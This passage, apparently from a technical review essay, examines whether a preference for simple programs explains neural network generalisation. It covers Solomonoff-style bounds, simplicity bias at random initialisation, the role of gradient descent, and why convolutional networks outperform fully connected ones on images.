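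But an excess loss that is negligible overall may still matter for the labels, which are also only about 0.014% of the data, because the regret bound allows all of it to fall on them. The better reason for optimism is that the learner can learn what it needs from the pixels. To predict pixels well, a program has to use the resemblance between neighbouring ones. Once the learner has found such a program, a convolutional classifier probably takes much less additional code, and by Hutter's refined bound only the bits still missing can cause further errors.

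### Can constants explain why architecture matters?

Artemy suggested that additive constants might explain why architecture matters on small datasets. If they do, ten times as many labels should reduce the upper limit on the average excess loss per label to a tenth.

Given the 280-character figure, this explanation can account for only a small gap on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Suppose a convolutional learner predicted every label with certainty. An ideal learner whose language included PyTorch would lose at most 2,240 bits in total (280 characters at 8 bits each). It would lose at least one bit whenever it gave the true label a probability of one half or less, so this could happen for at most 4.5% of the labels.

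Most of the 160,000 bits we get by counting the libraries cancel when we compare the two architectures, so they can't explain the gap between them, even though 160,000 bits would be enough to cover a very large one. A fully connected network also needs code for arithmetic on large tables of numbers, for computing adjustments to the weights and for running the training. The code that makes a network convolutional is probably closer to a few hundred characters. On this count, the constant could explain an advantage with hundreds of labels, or perhaps a few thousand, but not a large one with 50,000. Even on small datasets, the count only limits how large an advantage the constant could explain, and doesn't show that the constant causes it.

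However, a fully connected network stores its rule as weights, not as Python code. In Python, a loop can apply one template at every position in an image. A fully connected layer has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of the template for each position. A layer that connects 1,024 pixels to 1,024 units has about a million weights. For it to act as a single convolution with a template three pixels square, about 9,000 of those weights must be repeated copies of the same nine values, and the rest must be zero. Doubling the width and height of the image roughly quadruples the number of copies, while the Python loop stays the same length.

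If we treat the weights as the network's language, convolution may need a much longer description in it than in Python, and the extra length isn't constant. This could account for a large gap between architectures. But the explanation would be that one network's language suits images and the other's doesn't, which is the kind of specific bias Artemy's objection was about.

### Counting from what the learner already has

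Ebtekar and colleagues also use their preference for accessible rules to address the problem of language choice. Their "information vantage point" consists of the universal computer and a store of everything the learner can already look up. When a program uses something from the store, only the bits needed to specify what to fetch count towards the program's length.

Trockman and Kolter added ConvMixer to timm, a public library of vision models, so a program with access to timm can fetch the architecture by name. If the command takes 30 characters, or 240 bits, the break-even point in the worked example falls from 674 labels to about 72.

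Their limit on how far a rival can outpredict the learner has an exact form. Call the rival's code p, the data x and the learner's store q, and write M_q(x) for the probability that a random program with access to q outputs x. The information that p holds about x is the number of bits that access to p would save:

I(p : x) = log₂ [M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)].

Then, on any data,

learner's log loss − rival's log loss ≤ I(p : x) + constant.

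The proof compares the learner with a better-informed version of itself that can also read p. The better-informed learner could simply run the rival's code, so it does at most a constant number of bits worse than the rival. By definition, the actual learner does worse than the better-informed one by I(p : x). Adding the two differences gives the theorem. (The full version is slightly stronger, because it subtracts the information in the learner's store that the rival lacks.)

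If a rival's code contains the correct labels of 500 test photographs, it can beat the learner by about 1,661 bits, the amount of information in those labels. A rival that uses ConvMixer has almost no advantage over a learner with access to timm, because its code contains no information about the labels that the learner can't get from timm.

The constant in the theorem depends only on the universal computer, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the choice of computer matters little. If the learner has access to a better language, its interpreter is in the store, and using it takes only the bits for a pointer. Adding more to the store doesn't always help, though. Their example is Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Some of its books list the correct test labels, but the directions to one of them would be as long as the list itself. For the same reason,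 most gruesome languages won't mislead the learner, since picking one out takes about as many bits as describing its peculiar rule.

Part of the original view of simplicity survives, since there is still a single prior in which every extra bit of code halves a program's weight, and the theorem gives a reason to use it.

However, it explains why learners succeed on small datasets by prior knowledge rather than simplicity. The theorem compares the learner with its rivals and doesn't guarantee that any of them will predict well. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the process behind the data may still be complex relative to everything in the store. If two laboratories have the same 500 labelled photographs but only one has a library of vision models, the guarantee holds for each relative to its own store. The one with the library will probably do better, because the library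 contains the results of decades of work on images. Sterkenburg anticipated this when he wrote that arguments for a particular universal machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a partial answer by suggesting that unlimited computing power could make up for much of this modern knowledge. If so, the information that earlier learners lacked was much smaller than the code. But the researchers leave time-limited versions of the theory to future work, and a learner with ordinary computing power can't use a design that it could only find after an astronomical search.

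### Pretraining as payment in advance

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset before the task of interest. Ebtekar and colleagues let the store include the resulting weights, so pretraining can supply the constant's bits before the task begins. A ConvMixer with 700,000 weights takes 22.4 million bits at 32 bits per weight, about 135 times as many as it takes to encode all of CIFAR-10's training labels. Compression would reduce this a great deal, but 500 labels could never justify describing such a network from scratch. If the weights are already in the store, the learner only has to specify their location.

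A learner that has already encoded the architecture for earlier data doesn't need those bits again. Suppose a learner faces 100 tasks with 500 labels each, and the same 2,240-bit architecture suits them all. If it starts every task from a bare language with no memory of the others, it may need the full 4.48 bits per label each time. If it treats the tasks as one long sequence, it encodes the architecture only once, which averages 0.045 bits per label over all 50,000 labels.

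Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish two ways of using past experience. A lifelong learner treats it as the earlier part of the sequence it is predicting. A freshly restarted learner puts it in the store and starts again from the universal prior. If the past is a very long run of zeros and the next bit is a one, the lifelong learner incurs a large loss because it gave almost all the probability to another zero. The restarted learner can read the same history but still gives a one substantial probability, because it must do well against predictors evaluated only on the new task. Restarting therefore limits the loss on each task separately, but it gives a weaker guarantee on the total loss than lifelong learning does.

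Muhlstein describes all learning as a chain of this kind, in which each learner starts from the previous one's final beliefs. The chain runs through biological evolution, culture and science to the researchers who choose an architecture, and Muhlstein suggests that this inheritance is why neural networks do better than theory predicts. The first learner has only an arbitrary prior, so it may need an enormous amount of data before that prior stops mattering.

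## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Many common neural networks favour simple functions even before training, when their weights are random. But the strength of this preference depends on the network's components, and few of the experiments measure simplicity by program length. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than Furman's hypothesis that training searches for short programs.

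### Random weights and the functions they compute

Changing a network's weights usually changes the function it computes, though many settings of the weights compute the same one. The prior over functions is the probability that random weights produce each function. Researchers can estimate this prior by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random and recording which function the network computes each time. The share of draws that give a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

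Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, randomly sampled the parameters of a very small network. It takes seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and gives a yes-or-no answer to each. A function is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, sampling would in practice never produce the same function twice.

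In samples of up to ten billion draws, some functions turned up again and again. Their frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. By this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. (The lower end is an extrapolation, since no sample could reach it.)

Every function with a high probability was also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a version of Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and counts the new patterns in it. A list of 128 yeses scores very low, while a list of coin flips scores high.

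### A one-sided bound

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had already given a reason to expect this. Their argument covers many processes that turn random inputs into outputs. For a neural network, the inputs are weights and the outputs are functions. Anyone who knows the process can run every input and count how often each output occurs. A standard code then describes an output of probability P in about −log₂ P bits, so an output that occurs once in 1,024 draws takes about ten bits. Any output without a short description must therefore be rare.

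Since nobody can compute K, the researchers substitute an approximation such as the Lempel-Ziv score and allow for two constants. In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, the bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

The process must itself be simple, because a complicated one could favour any outputs, much as a language with words like "grue" can. Dingle and colleagues tested a complicated process built from a 32 × 32 table of random numbers. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these favoured outputs weren't especially simple.

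The bound alone doesn't prove that a network has any preference, because it would also hold if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. The sampling experiment was therefore necessary.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare but simple ones may be rare too. Under Solomonoff's prior, a simple function can't be rare, because coin flips produce its shortest program with probability 2⁻ᴷ. A network's weights aren't a general programming language, so a function with a short program may still need an exact and improbable arrangement of weights. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats the presence of many simple but rare outputs as a signature of this kind of bias. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) finds that such outputs come from unusually simple inputs,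 which are scarce.

Architecture can still matter, because a fully connected network and a convolutional network can both satisfy the bound and give the same simple function very different probabilities. Random draws will almost never give a fully connected layer the repeated weights it needs to act as a convolution, whereas a convolutional layer acts as one whatever its weights are.

### Weakening the preference

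A random network is unlikely to compute any particular complex function, but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. It will therefore usually compute a complex function unless P(f), the probability that it computes a given function f, falls fast enough with complexity to compensate. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by changing the strength of the preference for simple functions.

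They again used seven yes-or-no inputs, with a ten-layer fully connected network. Each unit applied a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to its sum. The researchers used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8. Small weights put the network in an "ordered" regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. Large weights put it in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences grow with each layer and similar inputs often get unrelated answers.

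At a standard deviation of 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. This cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity, so a random network was about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that random networks mostly computed complex ones. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), sums up the difference with the exponent a in 2⁻ᵃᴷ, where a = 1 in the ordered regime and a < 1 in the chaotic one. Small changes in a have large effects. If a were 0.9, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁹ = 512 times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

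The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. On simple targets, the ordered network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one. The gap in errors narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones.

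In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function more complex than a chosen limit. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, a learner that picked at random among functions that fitted the data made steadily more errors, because the higher limit allowed more wrong functions that also fitted. The ordered network's error hardly changed, because it rarely learned complex functions.

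They also tried to predict the results of training from the prior and the data alone. The data rule out every function that doesn't fit them, and a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is about 8% for a function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs when there are 64 examples. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found, then multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The predicted distributions of complexity closely matched those from 1,000 training runs for both networks, three targets and several sizes of training set. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

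This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the prior and the trained networks changed as predicted. Larger starting weights might also alter the course of training, but the prediction was correct without accounting for any such effect. However, the prediction covers only how complex the learned function is, and many functions share the same complexity.

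The full calculation isn't feasible for images, but the trends were similar. In networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, larger starting weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels to make the digit task more complex, the simpler network's advantage shrank.

Mingard and colleagues ask why large networks generalise at all. They explicitly set aside the question of how to improve a network that already generalises, which is where they place architecture and data augmentation. Their main experiments all use fully connected networks. They explain why such a network does better than a function picked at random from those that fit the training data, but they don't test Artemy's claim that good performance takes more than simplicity.

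### Which components create the preference?

In 2024, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas. Each formula combined the number 2 and the position i through addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with this length, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

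GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. To rule that out, the researchers also gave its predecessor, GPT-2, random weights and had each network generate ten binary symbols. Here they measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its repeating block, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Sequences with short blocks were exponentially more common. Repetition is a very narrow kind of simplicity, but the result shows that a transformer can have such a preference before training.

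Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, traced the preference to particular components. They gave networks random weights and two numerical inputs, then plotted the output over a grid as a greyscale picture. Simple functions gave smooth pictures, and complex ones gave pictures that looked like noise. They scored each picture by the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it, by the average order of the polynomials needed, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three scores were closely correlated.

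With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative sums with zero, almost all random networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised complexity, while the number of units per layer did not affect it.

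Teney and colleagues also built a network from sine waves with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. In an untrained GPT-2, switching the activation function to ReLU made the generated sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

Part of the benefit of good architecture may come from a bias towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers settled on ReLU and residual connections because these favour the low-complexity patterns common in real data. But they also found that different activations produced visibly different kinds of function, and their complexity scores didn't capture these differences. Adjusting the networks' preferred complexity helped on tasks that call for complex functions, but some networks still failed.

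### From weights to program length

Two theoretical results connect networks to program length more directly. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layers in a loop, have unlimited memory, and store every weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Such a network can run any program. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so keeps their overall size, or norm, small. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights, in units of δ², with which such a network can compute f. Musat proves that

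N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Stating the position of each non-zero weight takes about log₂ k bits, so describing a network with k of them takes about k log₂ k bits. A function of complexity K therefore needs at least about K / log₂ K non-zero weights, and each adds at least one unit to the sum. To convert a program into a network, Musat writes the program into the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large table, then adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

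The two sides converge very slowly in this construction. For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula K / log₂ K gives about 50,000, but by Musat's formulas the table needs about 376,000 non-zero weights. Even at a trillion bits, it needs about twice as many as the limiting formula gives. Letting K grow without limit also makes the additive constant negligible, so the theorem doesn't help with the choice of language on small datasets.

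The theorem also covers only the global optimum, the network with the smallest possible norm, which training may never reach. Musat briefly examined whether random weights also reproduce the universal prior, and the results were negative. If the weights are independent and the networks grow without limit, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still yield a useful prior over programs.

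Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, starts from volumes of weight space instead. Suppose some setting of the weights, w*, predicts yes-or-no labels well. Consider all the settings that match its predictions on every possible input, to within ε bits of log loss. Let C be −log₂ of the share of weight space that they occupy, so that a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives C = 1,000 bits. A Bayesian learner that begins with all weights equally likely then has an expected total log loss over N examples of at most

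C + Nε + the expected total log loss of w*.

This is the mixture argument behind Solomonoff's guarantee, with a share of weight space in place of a program's prior weight. If ε is 0.01 and there are 50,000 examples, the learner's loss exceeds that of w* by at most 1,500 bits on average. The bound doesn't require new inputs to resemble the old ones, because C counts only settings that agree on all inputs.

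Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, studies a similar volume: that of the parameter settings whose average error on the training distribution is below ε. As ε shrinks, −log₂ of this volume grows roughly as λ log₂(1/ε), where λ is called the learning coefficient. Halving ε therefore adds about λ bits, which is how Bushnaq connects the theory to description length.

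However, a function with a short program doesn't necessarily occupy a large volume. Bushnaq expects that a learner based on programs could do nearly as well as one based on networks, since programs can simulate networks. The reverse probably doesn't hold for every architecture, because many can't simulate a general computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but Bushnaq couldn't finish proving the reverse for them, because it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the simulated program.

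### How much is due to gradient descent?

These arguments describe a learner that picks weights at random from those that fit the data. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Its stochastic version, SGD, computes each change from a small batch of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data.

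Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can generalise without any help from the optimiser. Suppose a ReLU network with w units per layer and d layers can explain the data, and we draw the weights of a much larger network, with W units per layer and D layers, uniformly from all those that fit. The larger network's error on new cases is then at most on the order of

wdWD / n,

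where n is the number of examples and the formula leaves out logarithms and constants. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the larger network has about ten million weights. A small network can sit inside a large one as long as its units ignore the others. This constrains only about wWD weights and leaves the rest almost free, so the small network's function occupies a comparatively large volume. Simplicity here means that a small network of the same type can compute the function, which is a different requirement from having a short program.

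Experiments on the same question have given conflicting answers (reviewed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples. The resulting networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a method from physics to estimate how well typical networks that fit the data perform on larger datasets, and found that they did as well as SGD-trained networks or better in many cases.

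Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Waiting for random weights to fit hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The walk yields an estimate of how many settings of the weights produce each combination, and some runs took more than three weeks. For their basic network on MNIST, where guessing scores 10%, the accuracies on new images were:

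| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

With 30 images, random sampling does much better than guessing, so the architecture accounts for part of the success. Gradient descent adds another 30 percentage points. Its lead falls to 13.5 points with 600 images, and the gap also shrinks in most of the other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's own bias matters most when data are scarce.

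The conclusion is less clear if we compare errors instead of accuracies. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. The ratio of random sampling's errors to SGD's fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Either way, the optimiser contributes a good deal at every size tested, at least in these unusual networks.

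There is also a general reason to expect Bayesian sampling and gradient descent to differ. Bayesian sampling can pick any function that fits the data, with probability proportional to its volume, but gradient descent has to reach a function from its starting point through a series of small improvements. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an even or odd number of six particular inputs out of a hundred are on. A rule that uses only five of the six does no better than chance, so a partly correct guess gives gradient descent no improvement to follow. A function can therefore be simple, and even have a sizeable volume, and still be hard for gradient descent to find.

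The evidence that the two methods agree comes mostly from small or very wide networks. Mingard's thesis argues that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that this breaks down when networks learn new internal features of the data. Mingard and colleagues also expect feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets. However, when Teney and colleagues took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one, the trained network still didn't learn a complex function. The architecture's bias towards simple functions evidently affects training as well as the starting point.

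### What each result means by "simple"

Of all these results, only Musat's theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity itself.

| Result | Measure of complexity |
|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues; Mingard and colleagues, yes-or-no functions | Lempel-Ziv score of the list of 128 answers |
| Mingard and colleagues, images | Critical sample ratio, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between categories are packed |
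| Goldblum and colleagues, GPT-3 | Length of the shortest arithmetic formula |
| Goldblum and colleagues, random GPT-2 | Length of the repeating block |
| Teney and colleagues | Wave frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv score |
| Musat | Kolmogorov complexity, in the limit of large values |
| Bushnaq | −log₂ of the share of weight space |
| Madhow and Wang | Size of the smallest ReLU network that explains the data |
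| Pakman and colleagues | None, since they measure accuracy directly |

These measures often agree, but not always. A short program can generate the digits of π, yet a file compressor treats them as random, so Dingle and colleagues exclude processes that produce many outputs of this kind. A Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order in which the researcher lists the inputs, and there is a natural order for yes-or-no inputs but not for photographs.

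Parity, the function that is true when an odd number of inputs are on, is simple by some measures and complex by another. It has a very short program, and its 128 answers for seven inputs compress well when listed in counting order. But Mingard's thesis also measures complexity by the length of a function's disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. Parity on seven inputs needs 64 alternatives with seven conditions each, the longest such list that any function of seven inputs requires. The thesis proves that, in a simple type of network with discrete weights, this length corresponds to the smallest weight norm. Such networks learn functions with short lists and fail on those with long ones, so parity is complex for them.

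## How much does architecture matter, and can simplicity account for it?

Architecture makes a large difference when a network learns from tens of thousands of images, and a general preference for simplicity accounts for only part of it. After training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, a standard convolutional network classifies 93% of new images correctly, and a fully connected one about 75%. A penalty on description length closes part of this gap. Pretraining on 12 million other images closes all of it on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, a much larger and harder dataset.

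### What convolution builds in

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A fully connected layer that turns these into another 3,072 numbers needs 9,437,184 weights, one for every pair of input and output numbers. A convolution with a 3 × 3 pixel template and three output values per pixel needs 81 weights, one for each combination of the nine template positions, three input colours and three output values.

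Two assumptions, locality and weight sharing, produce this saving. Locality limits each output to a small window of the image. A window of nine pixels with three colours takes 27 weights per output, or 82,944 for the whole layer, about 114 times fewer than a fully connected layer needs. Weight sharing uses the same weights at all 1,024 positions, which divides the number by a further 1,024. A network with locality but no weight sharing is called locally connected, and comparing it with fully connected and convolutional networks separates the effects of the two assumptions.

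Every convolution is also a fully connected layer with particular weights. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) illustrates this with an image of two rows and three columns and a 2 × 2 template with weights f₁ to f₄. The template fits in two positions, so the convolution has two outputs. A fully connected layer computes the same outputs if its weights are (f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, 0) for the first and (0, f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄) for the second. A wide enough fully connected network can therefore compute anything a convolutional one can. Any difference in accuracy must come from which functions training finds.

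### Why training ignores the layout of the image

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that ordinary training of a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the pixels in the same way in every training and test image, we can compensate by shuffling the first layer's weights to match. When the starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve, the shuffled weights are exactly as probable as the original ones. Each step of gradient descent preserves the match between the two networks, so training on shuffled images gives the same predictions, on average over the random starting weights, as training on the original images.

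Plain SGD has an even broader symmetry. If we treat the 3,072 numbers as the coordinates of a point and rotate the whole space, the predictions still don't change, even though the rotation generally mixes the values of all the pixels. Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, loses the symmetry under rotations but keeps the one under shuffles.

This limits what a simplicity bias can do. Whatever preference a fully connected network has before it sees data, it must rate a function and all its shuffled versions equally. There are about 2⁸⁷⁶⁹ ways to shuffle 1,024 pixels. If each shuffle turns a function into a different one, these functions all have the same prior probability, and the total can't exceed 1, so none of them can have a probability above 2⁻⁸⁷⁶⁹. (Rules that ignore the layout, such as one based on average colour, escape this limit.)

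Solomonoff's prior has no such symmetry. A rule about neighbouring pixels can have a short program, while most of its shuffled versions need up to 8,769 extra bits to specify the shuffle. Simple rules about neighbouring pixels are thus rare under random weights despite being simple, which the one-sided bound on a network's prior allows. The network can still learn from the photographs which pixels belong together, since neighbours tend to have similar values, but it needs data to do so.

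Li and colleagues calculate how many extra examples a method can need because of the rotation symmetry. In their main task, each input is 2d random numbers, and the label depends on whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the rest. Any method with the symmetry needs on the order of d² examples to bring its error below a certain constant, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't depend on d.

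This is because a method with this symmetry can learn the rule only if it can also learn every rotated version of it, so the labels must contain enough information to identify the rotation. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, which is about 4.7 million for inputs of 3,072 numbers, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. Li and colleagues also tested a similar task on images, where the label depended on which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squared values. Convolutional networks consistently did better, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

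A second task covers methods like Adam. Each image is a single row of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the learner has to tell whether the white pixels touch or have one black pixel between them. Any method with the shuffle symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to get its average error down to 25%, whereas nine examples are enough to give a convolutional network a 99% chance of making no errors.

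Suppose that pixels 501 and 502 are black in every training image. Swapping them leaves the training data unchanged, but it turns a test image with the touching pair 500 and 501 into one with the separated pair 500 and 502. The learner must treat these two test images alike, although they have different labels.

Li and colleagues designed both tasks to bring out the difference, so the results don't show how large the gap is on ordinary photographs. The lower bound for shuffles is also modest, at only about 103 examples for a row of 1,024 pixels.

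Mori and Weber (2026) calculate the two effects separately in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*. In their model, a convolutional network with fixed weights generates the correct answers, and other networks learn to reproduce them from a stream of random inputs. If the P positions in an input are uncorrelated, a locally connected network goes through exactly the same stages of learning as a convolutional one but takes P times as long. This is because each example adjusts the convolutional network's shared template P times, once for every position, but adjusts each of the locally connected network's separate templates only once.

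Locality matters less in this model. If each position has D features, a template of the right size needs a number of examples proportional to D, and one that is too large needs a number proportional to D log D.

Positions in photographs are strongly correlated, which weakens the case for sharing weights. With six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and some noise in the answers, Mori and Weber's formulas give the convolutional network an eventual error about 3.2 times that of the locally connected one, if both take equally small training steps. If each uses its best step size, the locally connected network is ahead early in training and the convolutional one later, so even an assumption that is exactly true of the task can be a disadvantage at first.

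### What happens if we shuffle the pixels?

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained both kinds of network on ordinary images and on images with shuffled pixels, using the same random shuffle for every image. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

| Dataset | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
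|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

As the symmetry argument predicts, shuffling the pixels made almost no difference to the fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network went from leading by almost 30 points to trailing by two. Its accuracy fell considerably even when Ivan cut each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the 16 squares. A template with pixels spaced four apart recovered a little of the loss, reaching 62% accuracy on fully shuffled photographs.

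These results are hard to explain if convolutional networks succeed because they favour short programs in general. A program can undo the shuffle using at most 8,769 extra bits, or 0.18 bits per label over 50,000 labels. Encoding the labels by blind guessing takes 3.32 bits each, so an ideal learner with that preference would do only slightly worse on the shuffled photographs, but the convolutional network's error rate rose from 11.1% to 42.7%. Its advantage on the originals therefore depended on a specific match between its design and the layout of photographs.

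### Can a general penalty discover convolution?

A description-length penalty can lead a fully connected network to learn locality, but not weight sharing. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) began by measuring how much each of these two properties contributes to accuracy. He took a deep and a shallow convolutional network, removed weight sharing from each, and then removed locality as well. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows, where a pass is one run through the training data.

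| Network | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, 400 passes | 88.84% | 86.13% | 64.78% |
| Shallow, 4,000 passes | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |

Removing weight sharing lowered the deep network's score by less than three points, and removing locality lowered it by another 21. Mori and Weber, who used random numbers as inputs and an unlimited supply of examples, ranked the two differently.

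Neyshabur then looked for a general principle, not specific to images, that would favour locality. A network with few non-zero weights has a short description, because we only need to state the positions and values of those weights. Neyshabur's method, β-LASSO, penalises weights in proportion to their absolute size and sets a weight to zero whenever its absolute size falls below a threshold.

With this method, the shallow fully connected network's accuracy rose from 78.63% to 85.19%, which closed 78% of the gap to the convolutional version. Most of the remaining weights in the first layer connected each unit to a small neighbourhood of pixels. Units skipped some pixels within that neighbourhood, presumably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. The layer kept fewer weights than the locally connected version and only slightly more than the convolutional one.

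This is some of the best evidence for the simplicity view. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights breaks the rotation symmetry, because it favours units that use few pixels, but shuffling the pixels doesn't change the penalty. The training method therefore had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, and the network had to learn this from the images. Neyshabur points out that the network's accuracy would be the same on shuffled photographs, where a convolutional network does badly.

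Neyshabur's result has two limitations. Neyshabur trained on augmented images, so the engineer supplied some knowledge of which changes preserve the label. The method also didn't discover weight sharing, and Neyshabur's theorem on description length explains why that is harder. Stating a repeated weight only once saves bits, but we then have to list the connections that use it. Unless the repetition follows a simple pattern, that list can take about as many bits as we saved. A programming language can express a simple pattern as a short loop, but a penalty that counts non-zero weights is no lower when the weights follow one.

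### Does more data close the gap?

If the difference between architectures were only an additive constant, its effect should shrink as the amount of data grows. Bachmann and colleagues tested how well fully connected networks (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) could perform with more data, and compared them with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

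| Dataset | Fully connected, from scratch | Fully connected, pretrained | ResNet-18, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 82.6% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet | 31.7% | 51.5% | 69.7% |

Without pretraining, the gap was 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 38 points on ImageNet, although ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. ImageNet is a much harder task, and the fully connected networks received its images at a reduced size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Still, it gives no evidence of a fixed disadvantage that a million examples would make negligible.

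The pretrained networks had first learned to classify about 12 million images in 11,000 categories. They then overtook ResNet-18 on the two smaller datasets, with some help from averaging their predictions over 100 crops of each test image. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a poor inductive bias. However, pretraining used 240 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, and the networks were still 18 points behind on ImageNet.

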